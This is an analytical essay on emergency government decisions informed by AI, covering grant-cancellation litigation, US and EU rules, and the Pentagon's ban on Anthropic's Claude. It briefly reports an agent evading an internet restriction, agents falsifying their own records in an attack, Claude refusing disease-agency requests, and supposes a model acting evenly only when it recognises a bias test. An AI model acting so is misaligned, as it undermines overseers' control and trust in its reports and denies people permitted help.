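The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says that the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates. *Morgan* allows an official to rely on summaries, but the DOGE staff had not read the applications, so the information they passed on could hardly substitute for the applications themselves.

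Scholars and writers sued, and the government at first produced only 23 documents from the endowment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In December 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that these could not be the whole record of a decision about some 1,400 grants. She ordered the government to hand over material from DOGE and two other agencies, including a spreadsheet that officials had edited together, and let the challengers question officials under oath. In January the government produced about 3,700 documents.

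McMahon ruled for the challengers on 7 May 2026. She held that the government had violated freedom of speech by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it associated with them. It had also denied people equal protection by using race, sex, religion and similar categories without a legitimate reason. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* quotes her as saying that officials may not make these categories "the determinative factor" in such decisions. She also held that Congress had never given DOGE the power to cancel grants.

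The use of AI was not one of these grounds, and staff who applied the same criteria by hand would presumably have lost too. The case is weak precedent on AI, but it shows how far a court may go to find out how officials reached a decision. McMahon even refused to keep confidential a text exchange from an official's personal phone. In the data-centre case, a judge could ask for the exchange with the AI system and for shared documents and messages from every agency involved.

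The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. McMahon's judgment bars officials from enforcing the cancellations or giving the money to anyone else. In August she ordered that 2.5% of the payments be withheld for the challengers' possible legal fees.

### Hearings, public notice and presidential orders

The data centre's owner has a constitutional right to a fair hearing, but if the danger is immediate, the hearing can come after the order. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors stop dangerous mining at once and gives the operator a prompt hearing afterwards. Congress could pass a law for data centres that provides the same power and the same hearing.

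An agency must normally publish a proposal and invite comments before it makes a general rule. It can skip this for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it has to explain why. The director would need this exception to tell every large data centre in the country to install a cut-off switch by the next day, but not to give an order to one data centre, which is not a rule. Courts interpret the exception narrowly, but in 2004 a federal appeals court accepted it for rules that let the government quickly withdraw pilots' licences on security grounds. An agency that had known about a danger for a year and done nothing would find it harder to argue that its rule was urgent.

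The owner could challenge the disconnection order in court, and a hospital that lost access to its records probably could too. Neither could sue over the AI system's recommendation, which has no legal force until an official acts on it. A judge could suspend the order or send it back to the agency for a better explanation. To seek compensation, the owner would probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, a separate court for money claims against the government. McMahon took a similar view of the grants in July 2025, when she suspended the cancellations but declined to order the endowment to pay the money.

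Courts have much less power to review an emergency order if the president gives it personally. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court cannot set aside his decision as arbitrary under that Act. It added in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts cannot review how he used that discretion. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but does not define the term, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess such declarations. A president could therefore act on an AI system's advice without having to show a court that the advice was sensible.

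Courts can still decide whether the president had the power to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it. People and companies subject to an order also keep some procedural rights. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but an appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. By the same reasoning, the owner of a data centre ordered to disconnect might eventually see an unclassified AI recommendation, but probably not before it had to comply.

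### What M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Russell Vought sets out how US agencies should manage the risks of AI they use themselves (Vought, 2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, people's rights, public safety or critical infrastructure. AI is presumed to be high-impact if an agency relies on it for emergency services or the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure.

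The adviser in the data-centre example would very likely qualify as high-impact even if the director signed the order, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the agency could argue that the engineers' inspection was the real basis for the order and the AI system only prompted it. Agencies therefore have some room to describe an influential system as just one input among many, although in the presumed categories an official has to put such a claim in writing.

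Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk, separately from the security authorisation. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and they must safely stop any use that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

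The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment of that system, report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary. No one else may grant the waiver, so an agency that waits until an emergency to request it might be unable to reach the officer in time. The alert in Valencia had the same weakness because it depended on one regional minister.

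The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements. Software that follows only rules written by people, such as an alarm that goes off at 30 mm of rain an hour, does not count as AI and is not covered either. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the data centre's owner could not sue just because the agency had skipped a test. The owner could, however, cite the missing test when arguing that the agency had overlooked an important part of the problem.

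### Human oversight and the emergency exception in the EU

In Europe, the power to order a disconnection would come mainly from national law. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires member states to let an authority give larger data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or deal with an incident. The authority must give detailed reasons. It must also let the company comment first, unless that would hinder an immediate response.

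Article 14 of the AI Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require someone to approve each output, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

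The Act lists software that evaluates emergency calls, or sets priorities for sending out police, firefighters and ambulances, as high-risk. A system that sorted calls to Valencia's emergency line would probably qualify. The data-centre adviser is harder to classify, because the list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure but the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The bodies most likely to advise on a rogue AI system may therefore be exempt from AI-specific rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

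Before anyone uses a high-risk system, its supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 allows two emergency exceptions. A national regulator may authorise a system for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life or the protection of key infrastructure. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission if there are exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or without undue delay afterwards. A cybersecurity agency that was neither a police nor a civil protection authority would have to wait for the regulator's permission.

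If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it produced. The article does not cover decisions the authority has already made. Suppose a civil protection agency disconnects a data centre on the advice of an unapproved system, and the regulator later refuses permission. The agency would have to discard the recommendation while the data centre was still offline, and would need other evidence to justify keeping it offline. It might also have to delete material that the owner needed for a court challenge. Network logs that engineers had collected independently of the system would help with both problems.

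The exception is also narrow, because it lifts only the requirement to finish the assessment first. The regulator may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. An agency therefore could not use Article 46 to run a system that its staff could not stop.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that amendments had moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency dispatch. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, an authority does not need Article 46 to skip the assessment, because the assessment is not yet required.

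### Whether these duties slow a response

An agency that began this work after the alarm would miss its deadline. An impact assessment with an independent review could take weeks, and finding the right statute could take most of the hour. Vought tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, arguing that bureaucracy holds back adoption. Defenders of these duties reply that officials can do most of the work before or after a crisis.

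| Duty | Before the crisis | Within the hour | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Identify the statute and name deputies who can sign | Confirm that its conditions apply | Defend the order in court |
| Testing and impact assessment | Complete both, or obtain a waiver | Nothing | Update them with what happened |
| Evidence and reasons | Set up automatic logging | Read the main evidence and write a short explanation | Give the court the full record |
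| The owner's right to be heard | Keep a direct phone number | Call the owner | Hold a prompt hearing |

The duty to look at the evidence does take time in the crisis itself, but a careful official would want to do this anyway. In the earlier example of ten minutes to decide on a shutdown, ordering it at once costs 40 and, if the alert is real, prevents a loss of 100. If the official waits for the engineers to inspect the traffic and shuts down only if they find something suspicious, the expected cost is

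0.52 × 40 + 0.12 × 100 = 32.8,

where, on that example's figures, 0.52 is the chance that they find something and 0.12 the chance that the alert is real and they find nothing. Waiting also lets through some harm, *d*, in the 48% of cases where the threat is real and the engineers find it. It is worthwhile as long as 32.8 + 0.48*d* is less than 40, which means that *d* must be below 15. If the delay would let through more than 15 of the 100, the official should act first.

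For threats that fast, an agency could approve an automatic cut-off in advance. Vought accepts that requiring a person to approve an urgent automatic safety mechanism would be impracticable, but still makes the agency decide how to oversee it. Officials would have to justify the threshold and the expected false alarms when installing the mechanism, with much more time to consider them.

Later review is less reassuring to people who are harmed before it happens. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, won temporary protection for the grants 74 days after it sued, and a final judgment after 360 days. The owner of a data centre could ask for a faster emergency ruling, but that would do little for a hospital that needed its records that evening.

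A log may contain reasons the director never considered. The AI system that recommended the disconnection could write a page of plausible reasons in seconds, including a rejected alternative, and the director could sign it without reading it. The decision would then appear to comply with *State Farm* even though the director had done none of the thinking it requires. An agency could make this harder by recording which evidence the director opened and having her write the explanation herself.

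### Cato's proposed limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute is more worried that officials will claim emergency powers too readily. In October 2026 it proposed limits on how state governors could use those powers in an AI emergency. It wants legislatures to set the rules now, because several states revised theirs only after arguments over Covid-19. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

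Cato would require objective findings that others can verify before a governor declares an AI emergency. The findings could come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

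Cato argues that none of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. That is clearly true of the legislative vote, which comes later, but less clearly true of the independent finding. When OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, much of the evidence was in its own files, and an outside body would have needed access and time to check it. If a governor had to wait for such a finding, they might not be able to issue a lawful order by 15:00 even if a company had given an accurate warning at 14:00. A legislature could allow a governor to act alone for, say, 72 hours and require the independent finding before the governor could go any further.

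The limits on scope also need careful drafting. A ban on commandeering property might not cover disconnecting a data centre, because the owner keeps it, but a lawyer could argue otherwise while the copying continued. A law could prevent that argument and still restrict the governor by expressly allowing a short disconnection, naming who can order it and requiring a prompt hearing.

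## Dependence on AI suppliers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency can lose an AI tool even when the tool is approved and the agency has the legal power to act on its advice. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using AI from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after the government and Anthropic failed to agree on two limits on military use. Anthropic had not cut off the service. The Defense Department relied on Claude for intelligence work and took until October to stop using it.

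### The contract terms

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

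In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

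The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If so, the department had a good point, because the company might not answer in time. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that military operations become uncertain when they depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

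Both positions are reasonable, and the ordinary way out was for the department to buy from someone else. It chose a much harsher response.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

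Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump announced the ban, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two different laws.

In a four-page memo, Michael justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In her ruling, Lin found no evidence for the first claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Each new version is a separate model that the department and its cloud providers test before use.

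The government later stopped relying on the claim about access and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery. Any AI supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models. Its remaining reason was a loss of trust in Anthropic. This is hard to assess, because the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say that "we are very close here".

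### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the designations rested on different laws.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
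| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court read the law it was applying as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. The judges could therefore accept the department's fear that Claude's training would constrain an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the other, required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

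The courts also interpreted the same events differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The appeals court took this as evidence that Claude might refuse to cooperate in a military operation. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The appeals court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

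These facts give very little reason to expect sabotage and somewhat more reason to worry about refusals, though the department could have tested for refusals. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the appeals court's reasoning could apply much more widely, for example to a cloud company that says it will cut off a service if the government does not pay.

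On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, while the California injunction stops other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban.

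The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He describes broader limits than the two restrictions in the California court's record.

### What agencies had to replace

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the ban |
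|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The federal personnel office blocks Claude, and GSA says it will remove it from its USAi platform | 0 |
| About 6 March | The Treasury has removed Anthropic's models | 7 |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the ban and one designation | 27 |
| 27 August | Hegseth's six-month limit runs out | 181 |
| 30 September | A later Defense Department deadline | 215 |
| 5 October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

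Civilian agencies could switch Claude off quickly. The court record shows when they cut access, but not when they had an equally good replacement. The health department was already preparing to disable Claude on 2 March, when it told staff to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. A contractor for the Food and Drug Administration moved to a competing model.

Replacing Claude was harder for the Defense Department because analysts were using it within Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* describes how analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped them identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

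MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that Pentagon staff were still using Claude, including for operations against Iran, in the week before the department said it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows such tools are "not just plug and play".

The 220 days overstate the technical difficulty, though it is unclear by how much. The war with Iran began the day after the ban, so commanders had good reason to delay the change. Lin's injunction also removed some of the legal pressure for months, although the other designation stayed in force. The department already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests that a contract with another supplier does not guarantee a replacement that is ready to use.

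The department could at least keep using Claude while it prepared the change. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw the model overnight, analysts would have had to work without it during a war.

### Interruptions on the supplier's side

Two other events in 2026 raise that possibility. Claude Fable 5, a commercial Anthropic model, reportedly went out of service for about 18 days after its launch in June. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Tool use lets a model search the web, run code or open files.

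The likely effect on government users depends on how they get the model. An interruption to the commercial service would not by itself shut down a Claude Gov model that the Defense Department already had, because Anthropic cannot access it. It could affect an agency that used the commercial version, as the disease agency did. Press reports described OpenAI's pause mainly as a halt to training, so it may not have affected customers. If a similar pause covered an agency's product, officials could still use it to summarise text they pasted in, but not to search their network logs for an intruder.

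### Five ways to depend on a supplier

| Dependence | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal by the supplier | The company stops or restricts the service | OpenAI's pause shows that a company may do this suddenly, but not that it disrupted government work |
| Exclusion by the government | Officials ban a tool that still works | Strong: the 2026 ban affected civilian agencies, the military and contractors |
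| Technical outage | The tool fails or does not deliver in time | Some AI weather models did not deliver forecasts reliably in 2025 |
| Loss of staff skills | People can no longer do the work unaided | Little direct evidence from government |
| Hidden influence on advice | The tool favours certain answers without the user noticing | No proven case in the dispute, though developers could train it in |

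These risks need to be treated separately because a safeguard against one may not protect against another. Anthropic could not switch off the military's copies of Claude, so the department was well protected against the company suddenly withdrawing it, but that did not help when the president ordered the department to stop using it.

The ban is poor evidence on whether relying on AI erodes analysts' skills, because the analysts who relied on Claude most kept using it until other models could replace it. Nobody seems to have measured how well they would have worked without any AI. An agency might not notice a loss of skill for years, since staff who always work with AI have no chance to see that they have become slower without it.

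When Claude refused questions from the disease agency, the staff knew at once that something was wrong. They might never have noticed if a model had answered every question but left out one good option. A model can influence decisions this way without its developer intending it, because it can pick up a preference from its training text.

A government that asks an AI system about AI policy has a particular reason to check for bias towards the system's developer. Officials could ask the same questions twice, once about the developer and once about a rival. The system might recommend strict action against the rival in 60% of cases and against its own developer in 50%. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 800 of each, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, and the same gap would be very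 unlikely to be chance. Software can ask 1,600 questions in an afternoon, but a system that recognised the test might answer more evenly than in real use.

### When two tools fail together

Agencies often protect themselves by using two tools, and this works well only if they fail at different times. In this invented example, an agency checks its network with two tools, and each misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack

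0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of the time. If the second tool misses 80% of the attacks that the first one misses, both miss

0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.

In 1,000 attacks, both tools miss 40 instead of two or three. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together for the same reason. Products with different names may run on the same company's models, as Consult, Lex and Parlex did in Britain.

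An agency can measure the overlap by giving both tools the same test cases and counting how often they fail together. But ordinary cases may give the wrong answer for the crisis that matters most. Suppose 99 of every 100 attacks are ordinary, and the tools' errors on them are independent. The other attack comes from an AI system in the same model family as both tools, and they both miss such attacks 80% of the time. Overall, both tools then miss

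0.99 × 0.25% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 1.05%

of attacks. An average of about 1% looks excellent, yet the agency would be nearly blind to an attack by a relative of its own software.

This might happen for at least three reasons. A model may fail to flag behaviour that it would have produced itself. A trick that works on one version may also work on related models. And the government may have to switch off the whole family to stop the attack, which would remove its adviser too. A supplier might switch the models off first. OpenAI's September pause suggests that a company could restrict misbehaving models just when officials wanted their help. In the worst case, an adviser might also hide evidence about a related system. Researchers have not shown this in a government tool, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did falsify some of their own records.

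### Whether dependence makes officials reluctant to act

A government that relies on a model family also has more to lose by shutting it down. Suppose a shutdown would cost the public 20 units and prevent a loss of 100 if the threat is real. By the cost-loss rule, officials should act when the probability of a real threat is above 20%. If the government's own crisis team relies on the same models, and losing them would add 30 to the cost, the threshold rises to 50%. Officials would then have good reason to wait for stronger evidence, because the extra cost is real. A ready substitute that cut the extra cost from 30 to 5 would lower the threshold to 25%.

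One critical reply to Vaintrob's essay similarly argues that officials who depend on AI will be less willing to restrict it, because they would be hurting themselves. The reply points out that her essay describes how Microsoft's position in government lets the company get away with bad practices, but does not address whether AI companies could gain the same position. It also argues that governments fail to regulate AI mainly because they are unwilling, not because they are incompetent, so giving them better tools would solve the wrong problem.

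Vaintrob replied that governments need both willingness and competence. She expects companies to have even more influence over a government that has no expertise of its own or buys from only one supplier. This is a good argument for hiring technical staff and keeping several suppliers. It less clearly supports using more AI, since an agency can understand a technology without using it for daily work.

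The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence for and against the idea that dependence on an AI supplier prevents officials from acting. The government acted against Anthropic despite relying heavily on Claude. But the military kept using the banned product for seven months, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. The dispute is also a poor test of whether the government would impose restrictions, because it was punishing a company for keeping them.

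### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | Helps most with | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Withdrawal, outage, a ban on one company | Errors that both models share | Connecting, testing and practising with two tools |
| A model on government machines | Withdrawal and the supplier's outages | A government ban, and bias from training | Computers, staff and an ageing model |
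| Drills without AI | Loss of skills | Work too large to do by hand | Staff time |
| Emergency contract terms | Sudden withdrawal and disputes over use | A government ban | A higher price, or no deal |

A second supplier is useful only if the agency has already approved and connected that supplier's tool. If an agency has a 10% chance each year of suddenly losing its main tool, and a replacement takes 220 days, as the Pentagon's did, it can expect to lose an average of 22 days of use a year. With a backup that takes 5 days to bring into full use, it would lose an average of half a day. These averages are misleading if a crisis causes the loss, because the agency would then lose the tool just when it needed it. The agency should therefore choose a backup from a different model family, even if that model is slightly worse.

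Running a model on government machines gives officials the most control over whether it is withdrawn. They know which version they have, and it stays the same after they test it, which also means it does not improve. The agency has to buy the computers, fix faults itself and ask the supplier for a new model when the old one falls behind. An agency that uses a freely downloadable model, like the one Hugging Face used in July, does not need to ask a supplier, though the best commercial models are usually more capable. If a model was biased before delivery, neither option removes the bias.

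Drills take few resources by comparison. A crisis team of 20 people that works without AI for four half-days a year uses 40 of its roughly 4,400 working days, or less than 1%. A drill would show how much slower the team is without AI and which tasks it can no longer do. The team could never have done some tasks in time without AI, such as the log analysis that AI agents did for Hugging Face. It has to decide in advance what to leave out of such work, perhaps by checking only the systems that hospitals and power companies rely on.

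Contract terms can keep some disputes from becoming crises. An agency could negotiate the right to keep using the last version it tested for a year after the contract ends, notice before the supplier changes or pauses the service, and help with moving to a competitor. It could also agree in advance on a list of emergency uses, so that it doesn't have to ask the supplier for permission during an emergency. The supplier might charge more for these terms or refuse some of them. Anthropic offered to help with a move but would not give up its two restrictions, so better drafting alone would not have settled the dispute.

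No contract with a supplier can stop a government from taking a tool away from its own agencies. A legislature could require officials to have a tested replacement running before they take a tool away from crisis teams, unless the tool itself is dangerous. Existing law has a weaker safeguard in Section 3252, which requires the secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record to show which alternatives the department had considered.
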